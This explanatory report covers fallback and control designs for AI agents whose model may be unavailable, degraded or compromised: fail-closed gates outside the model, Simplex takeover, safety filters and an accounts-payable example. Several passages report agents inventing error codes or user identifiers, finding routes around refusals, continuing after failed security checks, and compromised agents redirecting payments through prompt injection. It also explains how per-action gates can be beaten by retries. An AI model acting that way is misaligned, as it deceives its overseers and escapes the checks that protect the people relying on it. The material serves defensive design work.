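# Fallback behavior for AI agents whose model cannot be trusted

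## What an untrusted model component is, and what a fallback must do

An AI agent is a program in which a learned model, usually a large language model, chooses actions (such as searching a database, writing an email or moving money) and ordinary software carries them out. Fallback behavior is what that software does when the model has stopped answering, answers worse than it should, or may be under someone else's control.

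Engineers designed fallbacks long before AI agents existed. When the cable of a railway semaphore breaks, the arm falls to the "danger" position and trains stop. When an elevator loses cable tension, its brakes grip the rails. Both designs work because the engineer knew in advance which state was harmless, and because a broken cable is easy to detect. Agents often lack both advantages, because stopping halfway through a task can itself do damage and a failing model can keep producing fluent, well-formed text.

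### The parts of an agent

Researchers commonly describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the software between the model and the world. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the model as proposing next steps and the harness as determining what the model sees, what it can do and how errors become visible. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides the harness into eight components and treats two components as distinct if they can fail separately. It separates the sandbox from permissions, for example, because either can fail while the other still works. The sandbox sets a boundary that the agent cannot cross, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary need no approval.

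That is also a good test for fallback, and six parts matter under it. The model component is the learned part. The surrounding code calls the model, parses its answers and enforces time limits. Tools are the functions through which the agent reads and acts, and credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make the tools work. Memory holds the conversation so far and any notes the agent keeps between sessions. A runtime monitor is a component outside the model that checks the model's condition or its proposed actions while the agent runs.

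A tool that works correctly can still return hostile content. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classifies functions that read emails and attachments as untrusted because outsiders write the content those functions return.

### Three conditions, and what survives each

A model component is untrusted when it is unavailable, degraded or suspected of being compromised, so nobody should rely on its output. These conditions call for different responses.

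An unavailable model gives no usable answer. It may be unavailable because of an outage, such as those on 3 September 2026, or because it was suspended, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in June 2026. This is the mildest condition because a missing answer doesn't mislead anyone.

A degraded model still answers, but worse than it should. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which language models diagnosed faults from streams of data, 1,600 times in all. In a comparison of two models, software could read every answer without error, yet in twenty safety-critical cases the model rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was high. Those models were working normally. A degraded one would presumably make more such mistakes, and a format check would pass them all.

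A model is compromised when an attacker has altered it or is steering it, for example through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a document or email it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent's legitimate access to steal data or disable defenses "while appearing to function normally". Operators will therefore often have to act on suspicion, before they have proof. How well they can detect a compromise at all is a separate question.

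The table sets out what an operator can still trust in each condition.

| Part | Unavailable | Degraded | Suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | There is none | Only after an outside check | No, including anything it reports about itself |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Yes | Yes | Only a clean copy from outside the agent's reach |
| Memory and conversation | Yes, up to the last completed step | Entries from before the decline | No, unless outside records show who wrote each entry |
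| Tools and their results | As much as before | Raw results, but not the model's summaries | Only results fetched afresh through tools known to be clean |
| Credentials | Yes | Yes | No; revoke and replace them |
| Surrounding code and monitor | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent could not change them |

The difference between an outage and a compromised model is clearest in the agent's memory. *MemLineage* (2026) models a system in which the host program writes some memory entries at a user's request, and the agent writes others when it decides that an observation is worth keeping. An outage adds nothing to this memory, but an attacker who steered the model for an hour may have left a note that a healthy replacement model will later read as its own.

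A fallback needs to revoke an agent's credentials before they expire. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a kill switch that the system checks at every authorization, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next action. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave records that look legitimate, and recommends that agents have no write access to logs.

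The model's own account of events is weak evidence in every case. *AGATE* (2026), a defense for agents' tool calls, gives no security weight to the model's claim that an action is safe or approved. Such claims can be false even without an attacker. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, found that agents invent error codes when no honest response would satisfy all the rules imposed on them, and that they do not stop once they have started. An agent may therefore report "database error 503" when no such error occurred.

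### Fail closed, fail open, fail safe, fail operational

Engineers have several terms for what a system does when part of it fails, and they disagree about how to use them. An electric door lock shows why.

Such a lock may be "fail safe", meaning it needs power to stay locked and unlocks when the power goes, or "fail secure", meaning it needs power to unlock and stays locked without it (iDigHardware, *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure*, 2022). Electromagnetic locks are always fail safe, according to Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, a guide for people who specify building hardware. Unlocking protects the people inside if there is a fire, but locking protects the property, and Greene asks whether a building should be open to anyone at every power cut.

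Real doors mostly avoid the dilemma. On most of them the handle on the inside works whatever the electricity is doing, and the two terms describe only the outside. The designer has treated leaving and entering as different actions with different rules. (Even the link between locking and property is loose: electric strikes on fire-rated doors must be fail secure, since a fire door has to stay latched to hold back a fire.)

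Computer security has the same confusion. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives "fail-safe" two definitions. One makes it a synonym for "fail-secure". The other covers a shutdown that prevents damage to data, property and life but may still allow a security breach. The glossary calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of internet standards documents not to use the word without defining it. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the *fail safe* entry gives only the damage-preventing sense, and the *fail secure* entry describes a failure that preserves security but may allow damage. Usage still varies. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), a proposed security design for language models, treats "fail-safe" and "fail-closed" as the same thing, and *Faramesh* (2026) uses "fail-secure" for a system that denies an agent's action whenever the component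 that authorizes actions crashes or times out.

In this report, to **fail closed** is to deny an action when a check or component fails, and to **fail open** is to allow it. Both terms describe only whether the action is allowed, not whether the result is safe. The product in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) offers both as settings. If the policy service does not respond, the closed setting refuses the agent's call, while the open setting lets the call run and writes an alert to a journal. The documentation recommends the closed setting wherever the policy is meant to be binding, but the product fails open by default.

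The timing of a denial matters as much as the setting. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denying an action before it happens from denying it afterwards, which only withholds the result. Denying a bank transfer afterwards is useless because the money has already gone.

To **fail safe** is to move to a condition in which harm is minimal. This may require action as well as refusal, because a robot arm that is pressing on someone can keep hurting them after it refuses its next command. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safeguard for robots that a language model controls, combines failing closed with failing safe. It fails closed for ordinary mission commands, rejecting them if the signature is bad or the checker has an error. But it can also authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force or returning to a marked position. A system that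 fails safe aims for a safe state, which is a condition it can hold without its model component and without unacceptable harm.

Some systems have no safe state they can reach after a failure. They need to **fail operational**, which means they keep performing their essential function because stopping would be dangerous. The usual example is an aircraft in flight, whose designers rely on redundant computers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, calls this fault tolerance. It contrasts redundancy, which can keep a function available after a component fails, with fail-safe systems, which may end a hazardous operation by withdrawing its permit.

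### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, answers suppliers' questions, and drafts and sends payments. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes existing software that does part of this job. That agent monitors mailboxes, analyzes invoices with AI and shows drafts to a human supervisor. It acts as a user with limited access, and Microsoft suggests that employees receive the invoices first to spot fraud. The agent in our example has more power because it also writes to suppliers and moves money.

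A misread invoice puts a wrong amount or account number into the records, and every later step uses it. Leaving the invoice unread in the mailbox for a day or two does almost no harm, and a clerk can always enter it by hand.

Answering suppliers is riskier than it looks. A wrong answer can promise a payment that is not coming or give one supplier's terms to an impostor, and nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. If the agent doesn't answer, suppliers get annoyed and phone instead.

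Drafting is the safest of the four actions because a bad draft does no harm until someone approves it. The danger is that a hurried reviewer who has seen two hundred good drafts that week could approve a bad one. Without drafts, staff prepare the payments by hand or the payment run goes out late.

The large losses come from sending payments, because money sent to a fraudster's account is hard to recover. This kind of fraud is common. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use hijacked or imitated email accounts to redirect payments, at $3 billion. That figure is not about agents, but an agent that pays invoices is exposed to the same trick. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker breaks into a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems,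 inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. Failing to send a payment also causes harm, such as late fees, a lost discount and eventually a supplier that stops delivering or cannot pay its own staff.

A wrong transfer does harm at once, while the harm from a missing one builds over days. So refusing to pay is usually right for an hour but may be quite wrong for a month. Whether to refuse also depends on the action. Schwarz allows for this with a "degraded-safe" mode, which permits only low-risk operations until a failed non-critical component recovers.

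### Four demands on a fallback

The first requirement is that the fallback's worst possible result must be bounded and tolerable. For the payables agent, that would rule out paying any account that no human has confirmed.

A fallback should also continue the service as far as it can. In the phone game described in *Less Is More* (2026), a small language model writes hints for players. When the model fails, the app shows generic hints from templates, so the game remains playable even if the model never produces a usable answer. Generic text is harmless in a word game, but it may be false when sent to a supplier who asks where its money is. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to make agents stop and escalate to a human when uncertain, and also to preserve partial functionality when something fails. Both instructions are sensible, but the guidance leaves operators to decide which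 takes priority when they conflict.

Independence means that the fallback must not rely on the thing that failed. Without it, one cause can disable both the normal mechanism and its backup, which is called a common-cause failure. The most obvious way to lose independence is to let the model work out its own recovery, which is what happens when a company specifies no fallback. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested agents after breaking the security services they were supposed to use. Many carried on without protection, in 68 runs even though a working signature check had returned a negative result. Every such lapse came after the model had seen the failure and planned again. The agents still completed the task in 78% of the lapses, so a measure of task success would have missed those cases.

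Last, the fallback must not leak information. Switching mechanisms usually requires passing on a handoff state, which contains the conversation history, plans, tool results and credentials that the new mechanism needs to continue. Any of these may reach someone who should not have it, or carry an attacker's text into a clean system. Information can leak even when an action is refused. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that denying actions by default gives "no protection at all" against disclosure to the service that evaluates them. For example, a policy service that blocks a payment may already have received the supplier's bank details.

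No fallback design does well on every criterion. A fallback needs supplier records to answer suppliers and credentials to pay them, but this access increases what it can leak and the harm it can do.

### Four positions

Designers fall into four camps over which demands to put first. One would fail closed, denying every action until the model is trustworthy again. Another favors the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a capable unverified one before safety is lost. A third is more concerned with keeping the service running, and would use stored answers (earlier responses served from a cache without calling the model) or a substitute model, often an older one or one from another provider. The last distrusts fallback (a different mechanism that runs only when the normal one cannot) and prefers failover, which switches to another copy or an equivalent already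 in regular use.

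## The case for denying every action (failing closed)

The argument for refusing comes from computer security, and its usual source is a tutorial from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults". It holds that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody gets in unless some rule says they may. (The name is awkward, because the principle concerns failing closed and not the search for a harmless condition.)

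Saltzer and Schroeder prefer refusal by default because a mistaken refusal is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected", whereas a mistaken permission may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the payables agent can pay only the accounts on a list that a clerk keeps, and the clerk forgets one. The payment doesn't go out, the supplier phones, and the clerk adds the account. If the company instead keeps a list of forbidden accounts and the clerk forgets one, the payment goes out and looks like every other payment.

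The argument assumes that refusing does little harm and that people notice it. Both assumptions are somewhat weaker for agents. Whether stopping is harmless depends on the task, and stopping a vehicle in traffic could be dangerous. People may also fail to notice a refusal, because an agent that is refused makes a new plan instead of complaining as a person usually would. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, reports that models have invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and have found other unsafe routes after software blocked the direct one. The software therefore has to report refusals to a person as well as to the model.

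Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, covers those other routes by requiring the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly include access during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A fallback runs at such times, when programmers are also most tempted to skip a check. Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

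### A gate outside the model

In an agent, a small program between the model and its tools applies these principles. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and enforces policy entirely outside it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate built to the classical standard for such programs. Every tool call passes through the gate, the agent cannot alter it because it runs as a separate process, and its rules are simple enough for people to test one layer at a time.

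When the model proposes to pay a supplier $8,200 for invoice 4471, the proposal is only text. Ordinary code parses it into fixed fields such as payee, account and amount. The gate then looks up the facts, taking the account number from the supplier ledger rather than from the model. Next it looks for a clerk's approval of exactly this payment. If every check explicitly passes, the gate sends the payment itself, using a bank credential that the model's side of the system does not hold. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) describes a gate that likewise checks each proposed call against facts from real tool results and the user's own messages, never against the model's claims. It decides in microseconds because it calls no model.

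The safest way to write such a gate is to start with the answer "deny" and let only one line of the program change it. Failures then need no separate rules. The answer stays "deny" if the policy service times out, if a reply is empty or the code cannot parse it, or if the checker crashes. It also stays "deny" if a clerk approved $8,200 on Monday and Wednesday's proposal is for $8,900, because the approval does not match the proposal. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, states the general rule that an action proceeds only if every enforcement layer that applies to it affirmatively does its part.

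This property is easy to lose without noticing. One example policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* blocks a message only if it goes to an outside recipient, draws on untrusted content and contains a secret. If the software fails to recognize the secret, the rule lets the message through. On its own, this is a rule of exclusion, the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned against, however strictly it is enforced.

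The gate must also be the only way to reach the tools, even when it has stopped working. *AuthGuard-R* states that a robot's controller must not run the model's raw command merely because the authorization program has crashed. The launch software and the watchdog (a program that detects when another has stopped) should therefore require every command to pass through the gate before it reaches the motors.

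Its tests also show why the model should have no part in the decision. Under hostile instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in about a fifth of the trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 60% or 83%, depending on the test. Both models are small, and the rates would differ for other models. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorized proposals from both models.

### What forty open-source agents do

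Few real agents meet this standard. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where the code of 40 popular open-source agents calls a language model and acts on the reply. The agents include the coding tools Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands.

A study like this has to find missing checks, which leave no trace in the code, and anyone who reads the code first tends to overlook the same checks. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents. The first described what each call was for, but not how the code did it. The second saw only that description and listed the constraints the program should enforce before the call, in the prompt and after the reply (the "expected contract"). The third read only the code and listed the constraints it enforced, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers then checked every step, some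 in full and some by sample, and made 17,428 judgments in all.

The expected contract is still an opinion about what a program should do, and the reviewers were among the study's authors. But they reviewed each expected contract without seeing the code, and every constraint had to come with a concrete failure it prevents.

The programs left 63% of the expected constraints unmet. Only 5.3% of the call sites satisfied their whole contract, although 82% had checks both before and after the call. The code typically checked the form of a reply, such as whether it parsed, but did less to check whether the proposed action was allowed.

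The verdict was "conflicting" for 130 constraints, meaning that the code permits the behavior the constraint forbids. Fail-open handling caused 57 of these conflicts (44%). The program responds to an invalid reply or an error by substituting a default, or it passes the failure on as if it were a normal result.

Gemini CLI has an optional policy check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The function can return in six ways, and five of them allow the call. It allows the call if the model's reply is empty or can't be parsed, or if the request fails. Two later guards would fail closed on an error, but the policy check has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow", so they never receive it.

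STORM, a research agent that writes articles, has a subtler version of the same defect. It uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate, and rejects the topic if the request raises an error or the reply begins with "No". Any other reply counts as approval, even one in which the model declines to answer. The code should require explicit permission instead.

This may happen because developers worked harder on keeping their programs running than on limiting what the model could do. After the model call, the programs had 479 constraints for handling errors and retrying, but only 114 that tested a value against an allowed list or range. Of the constraints that called for removing an ability altogether, such as giving the payables model no bank credential, only 25% had that protection. In the browser agent Skyvern, the policy engine denied an action in every test run, but the code that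 carries out actions never read the decision.

Weng and colleagues then tested which gaps mattered at runtime. Screening removed 83% of them, often because another check stopped the bad value or because the gap arose before there was any reply to act on. Among the rest, they found 60 distinct defects caused partly by a missing constraint, and 38 of these led to failures in testing. A small code fix that enforced the constraint stopped the original failure in all 38. It fully closed 23 of the defects but left a related path open in the other 15, sometimes because the decision needs a judgment about meaning that a fixed pattern cannot make.

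This is good evidence for enforcing rules in code, but weaker evidence for failing closed. Only one of the 146 fail-open gaps was a case where the missing constraint would itself have blocked or narrowed the path to harm. Unvalidated actions and checks that covered only the main path were much more common among such cases. The tests were designed to find harmful replies that the program would act on in its default configuration, but fail-open handling matters most when no proper reply arrives. The case against failing open therefore rests mainly on the code, where a check that allows an action on five paths out of six will not protect anyone during an outage.

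### Stopping in the middle of a payment run

Refusing the next action is simpler than dealing with those already under way. Suppose the payables agent is paying 40 invoices when an operator suspects that somebody is steering the model. The agent has paid 17, sent the 18th to the bank without hearing back, and has 22 left. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma for shared files. Letting a user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but withdrawing access at once may severely disrupt the work.

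The operator's first move is to press "stop", but the agent may keep acting. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks, using small programs with no model in them so that any failure had to come from the framework. None of the six fully did what its controls implied. Five can ask for human approval before an action, but in all five the request paused only one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. A human could then reject the run after that action had happened. Some tools finished their work after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout, and in one design, resuming a paused run repeated actions from before the pause.

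With live models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the defect was present but did no damage. But a model might well make 40 similar payments in parallel.

Khan's fix is again a gate outside the framework. It holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, drops rejected actions, suppresses duplicates after a restart, and blocks any action that arrives after a cancellation. It stopped every violation in the tests, provided that every action with outside effects went through it.

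Short-lived credentials give the operator another way to stop the agent. Revocation is quick, but it depends on a message getting through. Suppose the agent instead needs a five-minute pass to submit payments to the gate, and a monitor renews the pass while all seems well. If the monitor crashes or the network drops, the pass expires and the agent can no longer submit payments. Tallam defines an agent's authority to include only permissions that have not expired. A five-minute pass leaves time for several bad payments, but with a five-second pass every brief network interruption would halt the run.

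The operator needs a journal to find out where the run stopped, and the gate should keep it rather than the model. The gate writes "started" before it sends a payment and "completed", with the bank's reference, once the bank has confirmed it. If the gate wrote only afterwards, a crash between the payment and the entry would leave the payment unrecorded, so it must refuse to pay when it cannot write the first entry. The journal also has to survive crashes intact. *AuthGuard-R* describes a similar registry of finished missions and used steps, and warns that restoring an old copy could make a finished mission valid again.

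The journal shows that payment 18 started, but nobody knows whether the bank paid it. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice. If the bank supports idempotency keys, the gate can prevent this by attaching a unique identifier to each payment. When the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. *Agent libOS* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier system, RIFL, which suppressed duplicate requests using stable identities and durable records of completion. The gate should derive the key from the invoice and not accept one from the model, because a model that plans again may produce a new key for the same debt.

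What the operator does next depends on what went wrong.

| Payments | Journal | If the model was only unavailable | If someone may have steered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Started and completed | Leave them alone | Compare each with the ledger and try to recall any that do not match |
| 18 | Started, no result | Ask the bank; if it has no record, resend with the same key | Ask the bank; resend only after a clerk has checked the payment |
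| 19–40 | No entry | Pay later, with a fresh approval where the old one has expired | Discard the drafts and prepare them again from the invoices |

Recalling a payment is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. The idea comes from sagas, a database technique from 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into small ones and gives each an operation that can undo its effects. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that borrow from this tradition. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken so that it can undo them.

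How much compensation can achieve depends on the action. Zhai (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sorts agents' actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Reading the mailbox is idempotent because repeating it changes nothing, and a draft is reversible because staff can delete it. A payment's class can depend on who received it, since an honest supplier will return a double payment or credit it against the next invoice, but a fraudster will not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, notes that payments and other outside effects often cannot literally be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

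A suspect model must not choose the compensation either. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticizes SagaLLM for using model prompts to find the inputs for compensating calls, which leaves the recovery open to the model's errors. A compromised model is more dangerous, since it could use a "refund" to move money. Under *Agent libOS*, any compensation would need its own authorization, like any other protected operation. So for the payables agent, staff write the recall procedure in advance, and a recall goes through the same gate as a payment.

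### The price of refusing

The obvious objection to denying every action is that it makes the agent useless. Defenders of gates cite some encouraging tests in reply. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small hand-written checks raised both safety and task success on one benchmark. The benchmark scored the final state of the system, so a forbidden change also counted as a wrong result, and blocking it could let the task succeed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a system that completed more tasks because it replaced a forbidden action with a permitted one. Khan's gate added about a millisecond to each change and refused no legitimate changes in a customer-service benchmark. *AuthGuard-R* accepted every legitimate action in a hand-built test, though the test included only seven.

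All these results, however, come from gates that still allowed legitimate actions. They show that a gate can add little overhead in normal operation. When the model itself is untrusted, the gate has to refuse every action the model proposes, and the service stops.

A gate can refuse an action without discarding it. Tallam lists six responses besides allow and deny, including pausing an action, deferring it and escalating it to a human. The payables gate could put the 22 remaining invoices in a clerk's queue, and the clerk could pay the urgent ones by hand. The main drawback would then be the clerk's extra work, provided a clerk is available. Khan deliberately does not guarantee that every held action eventually gets a decision. If nobody checks the queue, unpaid invoices will accumulate without triggering an alarm.

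Somebody may also trigger the refusal on purpose, and limiting the checker's effort does not solve the problem. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a checker that fails open at its limit lets unsafe actions through, while one that fails closed denies service to legitimate users. Saltzer and Schroeder counted "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information, so a defender of failing closed cannot dismiss it as a nuisance. The formal proofs in *AuthGuard-R* do not cover deliberate denial of service.

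A gate that calls no model does much less work per decision, but it cannot make the judgments about meaning that some checks require. The other argument for failing closed is that refusing can do less harm. An attacker who forces the payables agent to refuse can delay payments, while one who forces it to fail open can take the money, so refusing is the smaller loss as long as the delay is short.

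The remaining objection is that some actions must stay possible whatever has failed. *AuthGuard-R* offers an answer with a small set of pre-authorized emergency actions, so that an emergency stop does not have to wait for a new mission. A separate policy defines the set, attaches narrow conditions on the robot's state to each action, and lets the robot ask for human help. For the payables agent, the set might contain holding a scheduled payment, revoking the agent's credentials and alerting the finance team, none of which sends money. A company could perhaps add the monthly rent, at a fixed amount and to a confirmed account, but it should not add "urgent payments", because anyone can call a payment urgent.

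The conditions are easy to get wrong. In an early test of *AuthGuard-R*, the policy allowed a robot to return to base but left out the condition that its battery had to be low, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. It rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition. Stopping and calling for help need few such conditions. An emergency action that has to steer a moving machine needs many more, and the emergency set then becomes a controller that somebody must verify separately.

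## The case for a simple, verified controller that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module checks each command from the capable, unverified controller and hands control to the simple, verified one while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and three colleagues presented the design in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while it runs. Sha (2001) made the argument more general, asking whether building software in several different ways makes it robust, as many people believed, and proposing a method of recovery based on "using simplicity to control complexity".

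*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a fast one. The programmer can still run the fast program inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gets the order wrong or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that a human could take the fast program's place.

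A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list. Software often can't verify that the command is correct, but it may be able to check whether the simple controller could still stabilize the vehicle afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest, including ones that may be wrong.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

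In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers an aircraft that uses classical control while intact and switches after damage to an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself in flight. He doubts that anyone could certify the automatic switch. He suggests using Simplex instead, in which the untrusted controller works inside an envelope that a certified controller protects.

As well as a verified simple controller, Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt this controller or the switch, that the controller always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed.

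### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A system can satisfy its safety constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so it satisfies the constraint, but no controller can stop it in time.

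The recoverable set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set, contains the states from which the verified controller can take over and keep the system within its safety constraints indefinitely. The set depends on both the controller and the machine. Better brakes, for example, enlarge it, which gives the unverified controller more freedom.

The switching rule follows from this definition. At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. If the verified controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the verified controller acts. A system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it, because the module accepts only commands that keep the system there, and the verified controller keeps it there by definition.

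Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The verified controller can brake at 5 m/s² but takes half a second to start. The car travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m during the delay and 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 m while braking, so it needs 30 m to stop.

A module that waits until the obstacle is 30 m away will usually switch too late. If it checks ten times a second, the car may be 30.1 m away at one check and 28.6 m away at the next. The module therefore has to add the 1.5 m that the car covers between checks, and let the unverified controller continue only if the obstacle is at least 31.5 m away. With one check per second, the threshold would be 45 m.

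These figures assume that the car keeps a constant speed until the next check. If the unverified controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in that tenth of a second, the car would need about 32.6 m. A wet road makes a bigger difference. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 52.5 m, and a module that still uses 31.5 m will switch controllers too late to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for the worst plausible road, but the verified controller will then take over earlier and more often.

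Unnecessary takeovers are also a problem. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground, has three groups of requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, but the system can only do that if pilots leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false maneuver would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers had test pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

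Designers also have to decide when the unverified controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. An unlatched system may suit a controller that occasionally makes a bad move. It would be a poor choice for a model that somebody may have compromised, because the attacker could make the model behave well until it regained control.

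### Black-Box Simplex and safety filters

The original design requires engineers to find a verified controller and its recoverable set in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note that there is no direct way to do this for many nonlinear systems. Their alternative requires engineers to verify only the decision module, not the controller.

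At each step, the capable controller proposes a command. A second controller, also unverified, adds further commands that should bring the system to a condition it can hold forever, such as a car parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe throughout, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest as a plan. If the next proposal is unsafe or arrives too late, the module follows the stored plan instead. The system therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on, provided it had one at the start.

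Mehmood and colleagues tested this design in simulations of F-16 aircraft flying toward one another. They used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft as the second controller. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, when the required distance was 1,500 feet. With the decision module, the closest pair was 1,602 feet apart. In a test with 15 aircraft, the design kept the closest pair half a foot beyond the limit. But the proof of safety alone means little, as they acknowledge, because a module that rejected every new plan would also be provably safe.

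A safety filter adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. Many filters use a control barrier function, which gives each state a number that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this number may fall as the state nears the edge. It chooses the permitted command closest to the one the unverified controller proposed. In the car, a filter might ease off the throttle early, whereas Simplex would brake hard later.

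All these designs depend on knowing the current state and how the system responds to commands. For classic Simplex, engineers can do most of the analysis in advance. Black-Box Simplex needs a model of the system that is accurate and fast enough to simulate at every step. A barrier filter needs equations of motion in a suitable form and a mathematical description of the edge of the safe region. When an agent emails a supplier, engineers can't analyze the supplier's reaction in advance, simulate it accurately, or describe it with such equations.

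### When safety does not depend on the model

Simplex appeals to agent developers because it is meant to let them change the model without repeating the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues list this among its advantages. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when it holds in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*.

It fails for a common kind of gate, one that tests each proposed action separately. Suppose the test admits 5% of bad actions, and the agent proposes another action after each rejection. If all the proposals are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*, which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. This can happen without an attacker, because agents routinely make a new plan after a refusal. Software that generates many answers and uses the first one to pass has the same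 problem.

The errors may not be independent. If the test makes the same mistake about every bad proposal, the chance that one passes stays at 5% regardless of the number of retries. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the chance reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Allowing only three attempts would hold it to about 14% per invoice if the errors are independent, but the agent handles many invoices.

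The remedy is for the gate to certify a whole set of admissible actions, without relying on the proposal. The error rate is then the chance that the set contains even one bad action. However often the model tries, it can only pick something from the set. Wan and colleagues prove that limiting this chance is both necessary and sufficient for limiting the chance that a bad proposal goes through, whichever model makes the proposals. (A "bad" action here is one that might break the safety requirement or leave the fallback unable to recover. Some such actions would turn out to be harmless, so the condition is not strictly necessary for safety itself.)

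For the payables agent, the gate could use the ledger to list the eleven invoices that are due today and have a clerk's approval, each with its account and amount. The agent could pay those eleven in any order, and the gate would reject any other payment, however persuasively the agent described it. Asking another language model whether a payment looks legitimate would instead test one proposal at a time.

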